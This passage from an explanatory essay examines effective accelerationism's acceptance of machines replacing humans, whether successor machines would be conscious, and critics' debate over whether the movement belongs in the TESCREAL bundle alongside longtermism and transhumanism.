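The Independent found that the movement's supporters see no need to agree on every point. It reports that critics have attacked the founder, Verdon, for saying he is comfortable with machines replacing biological humans, and that a supporter named Pandey called this evolution rather than "extinction". Biologists use the word pseudoextinction for a species that disappears by turning into its descendants. Pandey would have a point if people altered themselves over many generations until nobody of the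 present kind remained. Nobody would need to die early in that case. Verdon's list of futures allows for this, but also for people being displaced by machines they had built separately. That would be extinction in the ordinary sense, however much human culture the machines inherited.

### Would the successors be conscious?

If the machines had no experiences, even someone who cared only about the total amount of consciousness would regard replacement as a catastrophe. Jezos and bayeslord tell readers of the *Notes* not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would act cleverly without feeling anything, because conscious minds will outcompete them. They suppose, without offering evidence, that consciousness appears when intelligence passes a certain scale, much as water turns to ice at a certain temperature.

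Their argument works only if consciousness makes a mind more capable and no unconscious process could do the same work as efficiently. Evolution gives some support to the first claim. William James argued in 1890 that if feelings had no effect on behaviour, it would be a strange coincidence that burns hurt and food is pleasant. Natural selection could match feelings to dangers and benefits only if the feelings affected behaviour. A mind that is aware of itself may also be better at noticing its own mistakes and planning around its weaknesses.

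The second half is much weaker. Engineers don't have to build minds out of neurons or start from the brains of simpler animals, as natural selection did. Chess programs beat every human player, but hardly anyone thinks the programs enjoy winning. A machine could also keep a detailed model of itself and correct its errors without having any subjective experience.

Verdon undercut his own premise when he told Hsu that pain and pleasure are a "biased and noisy" estimate of how likely a creature is to persist, and that it would be better to measure persistence directly. If so, competition should favour machines that calculate their chances accurately over machines that suffer, and nothing in his account requires the accurate machines to feel anything. He also said that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics. But physicists have no unit for consciousness either,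 so he can't dismiss suffering on these grounds and still treat consciousness as precious.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how competition could lead digital minds to split their work into specialised modules and buy the best module for each task, much as a firm hires an outside accountant. Each step would raise productivity, but if consciousness depends on having a whole mind of roughly the human kind, it could disappear along the way. Bostrom called the result "a Disneyland without children", a civilisation richer and cleverer than ours with nobody there to benefit.

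Bostrom presents the displacement of conscious systems by unconscious ones as a possibility, not a forecast, but a small advantage would be enough to cause it. If the two kinds started out equal in number, and the ratio of unconscious to conscious systems grew by 1 per cent a year, unconscious systems would outnumber conscious ones by 99 to 1 after about 460 years. If consciousness gave the advantage, selection would instead favour conscious systems. Nobody knows which kind has the advantage, so anyone who wants to fill the galaxy with consciousness has a strong reason to find out before letting machines take over.

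### The objection from human dignity

Even if the machines were conscious and happy, replacing humans with them could still wrong the people displaced. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) accuses the movement of "subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative framed as inevitable". On a common understanding of dignity, nobody may trade away a person's worth for a larger total elsewhere. It would be wrong to kill one person to make room for ten happier ones, whether the ten were humans or machines.

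Techdirt is mostly concerned with who gets to decide. It relies mainly on Andreessen's manifesto, which leaves the choice of technologies to markets, and concludes that this would let a few rich technologists determine humanity's course without answering to voters. That objection applies to both Andreessen and Verdon, but the objection about replacement applies mainly to Verdon, since Andreessen insists that machines serve humans. Calling the manifesto "21st century fascism" goes too far, because Andreessen wants to shrink the state's role, whereas fascists wanted the state to control everything.

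Verdon could reply that he is the one defending people's freedom. He told Hsu that he would rather die than live under a world government that used a single AI to manage the population. A ban on AI or genetic enhancement would also override the wishes of people who want them. This is a fair point against a global ban, but it does less to show that people could freely refuse his future. Verdon says people may decline to climb the Kardashev scale, but that others will climb it and leave them behind. He also expects people who stay as they are to die out, so their consent would mean very little.

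## Does effective accelerationism belong in the TESCREAL bundle, given its hostility to AI safety?

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, pronounced "tess-cree-all", for seven ideologies that they regard as one bundle. Effective altruism is one of the seven. Effective accelerationism is not, but Torres argues that it belongs to the same family, even though accelerationists treat effective altruists as their main opponents. The letters stand for:

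- Transhumanism, the wish to go beyond the limits of human biology.
- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism whose followers want intelligence and order to expand without limit.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will soon surpass humans and transform history.
- Cosmism, the hope that our descendants, including minds uploaded to computers, will spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
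- Rationalism, here meaning the community around the forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason better and worry a great deal about AI.
- Effective altruism, the evidence-based effort to do the most good.
- Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Gebru and Torres set out their case in an April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They argue that a system meant to do everything, unlike one with a defined job, can't be properly tested. They also ask why so many companies want to build AGI. Their answer, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, is that the ideas behind the goal are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

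Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists four features that Gebru and Torres attribute to the whole bundle. The ideologies have common roots and overlapping memberships. Their followers expect a utopia or an apocalypse. Discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ are widespread among them. The ideologies and their variants have great influence in the technology industry, thanks partly to billionaire backers.

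Gebru and Torres's paper mentions e/acc. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which cites the paper section by section, lists e/acc under 2023 as a "new variant" whose followers believe that slowing AI will cost lives. Gebru and Torres therefore seem to have counted e/acc as a version of the bundle without giving it a letter in the acronym.

The claim about eugenics is strongest for transhumanism. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock through breeding. Julian Huxley, who named transhumanism in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres call the push for genetic enhancement that began in the 1990s a second wave of eugenics. Advocates of enhancement reply that they want people to choose freely, unlike earlier eugenics programmes such as California's, which sterilised people by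 force from 1909 to 1979. Gebru and Torres doubt that attitudes changed as much as methods, and cite messages from a 1996 Extropian mailing list in which leading members ranked races by intelligence.

Descent from transhumanism is much harder to see in effective altruism, which began as a campaign against global poverty. Many of its leaders later took up ideas that transhumanists had developed, so transhumanism influenced the movement but did not give rise to it.

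### The quarrel over AI risk

Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", according to Torres's December 2023 Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Longtermists consider the danger serious and describe a race between people making AI more capable and those trying to make it safe. Many of them want governments to slow or stop work on capabilities until safety research catches up. Accelerationists call them "doomers" and "decels". Torres points out that many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and take little interest in AGI, so "longtermists" is a better name for the accelerationists' opponents.

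For a longtermist, even a "near zero" risk of extinction may be too high. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that every year of delay in settling space wastes a vast number of possible lives, but he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth. That cut is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, and even a cut of one in a million would be worth a thousand years.

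Someone who shares Bostrom's goal can still oppose a pause, but only by arguing that the risk is practically nil, that a pause would not reduce it, or that a pause would create comparable dangers. Verdon makes the first and third arguments, holding that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth". Andreessen mostly argues from the lives that AI could save soon. Even a ten-year delay matters enormously to people who are ill today, so this is a serious reason for speed, though not a longtermist one.

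The two sides also disagree about what would make AI safe. Accelerationists want many AGIs in many hands, so that good systems can restrain a dangerous one. Torres compares this to the National Rifle Association's argument that good people with guns stop bad people with guns. The accelerationists' approach works only if defence is at least about as easy as attack. Suppose each of a thousand independent systems had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster that the others could not stop, such as releasing an engineered virus. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 63 per cent. If the other systems could usually contain the damage, having many of them would be much safer, and a single AGI under one government's control might be the greater danger.

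### Torres's case for a family dispute

Torres thinks these disagreements are small compared with what the two camps have in common. Torres writes in Truthdig that on a map of ideologies five feet square, e/acc and effective altruism would be about an inch apart. AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, would be three feet away. Torres concludes that the two camps are having a family dispute, and that e/acc, like the "doomers", doesn't need its own letter in the acronym because both are variants of the same movement.

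The best evidence that effective accelerationism belongs in the bundle is its similarity to Extropianism. Extropians favour free markets and propose a "proactionary principle", which requires anyone deciding whether to create a technology to count the harm of not creating it. Andreessen reasons in the same way when he calls slowing AI a form of murder. Extropians also believe in "spontaneous order", an idea close to Jezos and bayeslord's case against central control. Verdon's company, Extropic, takes its name from a word Extropians popularised.

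That name is compatible with the movement's talk of following the universe's drive towards entropy, even though Extropians use "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. Max More, a founder of Extropianism, defined extropy in terms of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The two ideas are compatible because a living thing maintains its own order by increasing the entropy of its surroundings.

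The connection with singularitarianism is looser. The "technocapital singularity" that Jezos and bayeslord expect would come from a whole economy. Singularitarians more often expect an AI to redesign itself repeatedly, which could happen inside a single laboratory. Both groups still expect a break in history, and Verdon shares the singularitarian hope that humans will merge with machines.

Verdon has also said that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism". Giulio Prisco, an Italian cosmist, welcomed the movement as a new instance of the "common spirit" he sees in cosmism, futurism and extropy, though he prefaced the remark with "I guess".

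The overlap with effective altruism begins with the name, which was partly a joke. But Verdon also defines "effective" as finding the actions with the highest impact on the growth of civilisation, and an effective altruist might define it the same way with a different goal. He has called e/acc a form of "emergent altruism" that works through competition, and said that the two movements "align on quite a few things".

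Torres finds a closer match in longtermism. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill writes that if future people will be well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, and he bases a moral case for settling space on this. He also fears technological stagnation and suggests that AGI could do the work of human researchers if the population declines. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* extends the Kardashev scale to a civilisation that harnesses the energy of the entire universe, about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts.

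These passages show that leading longtermists want a very large civilisation, but not that they value energy use for its own sake. MacAskill's claim depends on people being well off, and Ord's figure is an estimate of how much energy a civilisation could command.

Torres claims that e/acc is closely aligned with every ideology in the bundle but offers very little evidence that it is aligned with rationalism. The main evidence is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, set up his research institute in 2000 to "accelerate toward artificial intelligence". He shared the accelerationists' aim then, but gave it up after deciding that AGI would probably kill everyone, a view they reject.

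### Are transhumanists attached to biology?

In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord contrast their indifference to the biological substrate with transhumanism. Torres replies that most transhumanists are not attached to biology either. Many hope to upload their minds to computers or to create entirely artificial successors. Ord writes that keeping humanity as it is forever might "squander our legacy", and Bostrom has argued that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology could be an existential catastrophe.

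Torres is right that the *Notes* misdescribes transhumanism as clinging to flesh, since transhumanists want to leave their bodies behind. Verdon himself speaks of a "transhumanist path forward" through merging humans with machines. On this point, Jezos and bayeslord agreed with many of the people they criticised, though they claimed to differ from them.

But Torres goes too far in concluding that longtermists would be fine with machines replacing biological life so long as the machines were conscious. Torres bases this on Bostrom's warning that replacement by unconscious machines would be a catastrophe, which does not imply that replacement by conscious machines would be acceptable.

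Ord and Verdon also disagree about who should decide humanity's future. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Verdon expects competition to decide, and expects people who decline to change to die out. Both leave room for post-human minds, but a person who wanted to remain human would have much better prospects under Ord's plan.

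### Does it share the bundle's features?

Whether e/acc belongs in the bundle depends on whether membership means shared ancestry, beliefs or practical aims. The case based on ancestry is fairly good. The founders took vocabulary and arguments from Extropians and other transhumanists, and they work in the same industry, where the two camps have long argued. But e/acc also draws on Nick Land, whose ideas about capitalism owe little to effective altruism or rationalism. His influence counts against treating e/acc as simply an offshoot of the bundle, but it doesn't rule out a shared ancestry.

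The connection to eugenics is more distant. One direct link is Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Jezos and bayeslord cite in praise of variety. Fisher was a committed eugenicist, and the 1930 book in which he published the theorem ends with five chapters on human society, including his worries about the low birth rate of the upper classes. But biologists of every political opinion use Fisher's mathematics, so Verdon's hope that people will rewrite their own genes is a better reason to connect him with what Gebru and Torres call second-wave eugenics.

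E/acc has what Gebru and Torres call an eschatology, a doctrine of humanity's ultimate fate. Its utopia is a civilisation spread across the stars, and its apocalypse is the loss of consciousness from the universe. Jezos and bayeslord call that loss "the absolute worst outcome" and accept that advancing technology makes it easier to bring about. They differ from longtermists mainly in where they expect the danger to come from.

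Torres argues that Andreessen fits the same pattern and is as worried about existential risk as the longtermists are, because he sees "decels" as a threat to his own vision of progress. This stretches the term to cover anything a person strongly opposes. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among his enemies, so it is simpler to conclude that he rejects the idea.

There is little evidence of discriminatory attitudes. Torres describes Land as a racist, but people can borrow Land's idea of capitalism without accepting his views on race. Torres's article contains no example of Verdon or bayeslord ranking people by race or IQ. The closest example is Verdon's later prediction that people who refuse to change will become "low fitness", which resembles the eugenicists' division of people into the fit and the unfit. But eugenicists wanted the state to act on that division, while Verdon says he is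 describing what competition will do.

E/acc gained its influence mostly through Andreessen, one of the billionaires whom Gebru and Torres name as supporters of the bundle or its vision. That influence is a reason e/acc matters, but it doesn't determine what kind of ideology e/acc is, because a movement could lose all its rich backers and keep the same beliefs.

### A shared creed or a shared conversation?

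The beliefs overlap only partly. Jezos and bayeslord describe civilisation's purpose in terms of energy and growth, while longtermists want to increase value, which many of them understand as wellbeing. Torres replies that using as much energy as possible "might be the best way" to maximise value. As long as that was true, the two groups would recommend the same actions. But a longtermist who learned that the machines filling a galaxy were miserable would have a reason to switch them off, while someone who cared only about growth would not.

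Ozy Brennan makes a related objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions that would surprise an outsider. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan sees these as the premises of a debate rather than a common creed.

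Brennan compares the pair to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equality before the law, and could usefully call this shared outlook "liberal democracy". But the peasant would be wrong to infer that the parties want the same policies. Brennan argues that Torres too often makes the same kind of mistake, writing as though anyone who holds one TESCREAL belief holds them all, when an effective altruist, for example, can fear AI without being a transhumanist.

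The comparison also supports Torres's case, because "liberal democracy" is a useful label. Brennan is also less persuasive when concluding that Torres's critique comes from rejecting all technological progress. Torres has called for halting innovation, and Brennan is right to ask what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. But Torres can have an unworkable plan for society and still classify other people's ideas correctly.

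Other critics object to the grouping itself. In 2023, the writers Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the attack on TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory, arguing that Gebru and Torres had joined philosophies with incompatible tenets. The philosopher Seth Lazar considers the term "highly polemical" and says it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the seven philosophies as one social circle, but people can absorb cosmist ideas without meeting a cosmist.

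The term also has defenders. David Z. Morris, who has written about the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, calls the paper an "invaluable map" of these ideologies. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, whose article DAIR recommends, uses the term to argue that doomers and accelerationists distract from questions about whom AI systems include and exclude. This is probably the term's most defensible use, because someone who wants more attention for people harmed by biased software today can reasonably group together those who mostly argue about the far future.

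Writers still use the term. In the later reference article *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and argues that "TESCREALism" has had enormous influence in Silicon Valley since about 2015. Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, told readers of a Catholic magazine in October that TESCREAL amounts to a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". Calling it a religion will lead readers to expect a creed, even though the ideas in a bundle can conflict.

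### What can anyone predict from the label?

If "TESCREAList" describes both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI will cause deaths, then nobody can use the label to predict whether a person wants to slow AI development, the most important question in AI policy. A legislator counting votes for a moratorium would learn more by asking how likely each person thinks AI is to cause human extinction.

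The TESCREAL label may still help predict people's views on other questions. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, joked that people who are "e/acc" about everything except the most dangerous technologies are already known as doomers. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Sam Altman at OpenAI, called himself "basically e/acc" on everything except building human-level AI. Someone who knew only that these men were "TESCREALists" could have guessed that they favour technological progress in general.

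Torres overgeneralizes from this, claiming that longtermists are libertarians who make an exception for AGI and other advanced technologies. Some are, but most effective altruists who answer the movement's own surveys place themselves on the left or centre-left, so Bensinger and Shear's politics are not typical of the whole group.

Gebru and Torres reply more convincingly that people who feared AGI helped pay for the race to build it. Globaia collects examples from the paper. DeepMind's early backers included Jaan Tallinn, a rationalist who has also funded work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist. Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant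 AI experiments and founded his own AI company three months later.

These backers could say that AGI was coming anyway and that careful people should build it first. An accelerationist would not need that excuse but would have welcomed the same investments. Many longtermists wanted AGI built safely and were willing to finance the attempt, so the two groups were closer in their practical aims than in their rhetoric.

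This explains more about the founding of the AI companies than about the current dispute. A donor who funded a laboratory because it promised to be careful can withdraw support if it stops being careful, and Yudkowsky's followers now want governments to shut such laboratories down. Accelerationists would fight that policy even if they shared all of its supporters' hopes for the distant future.
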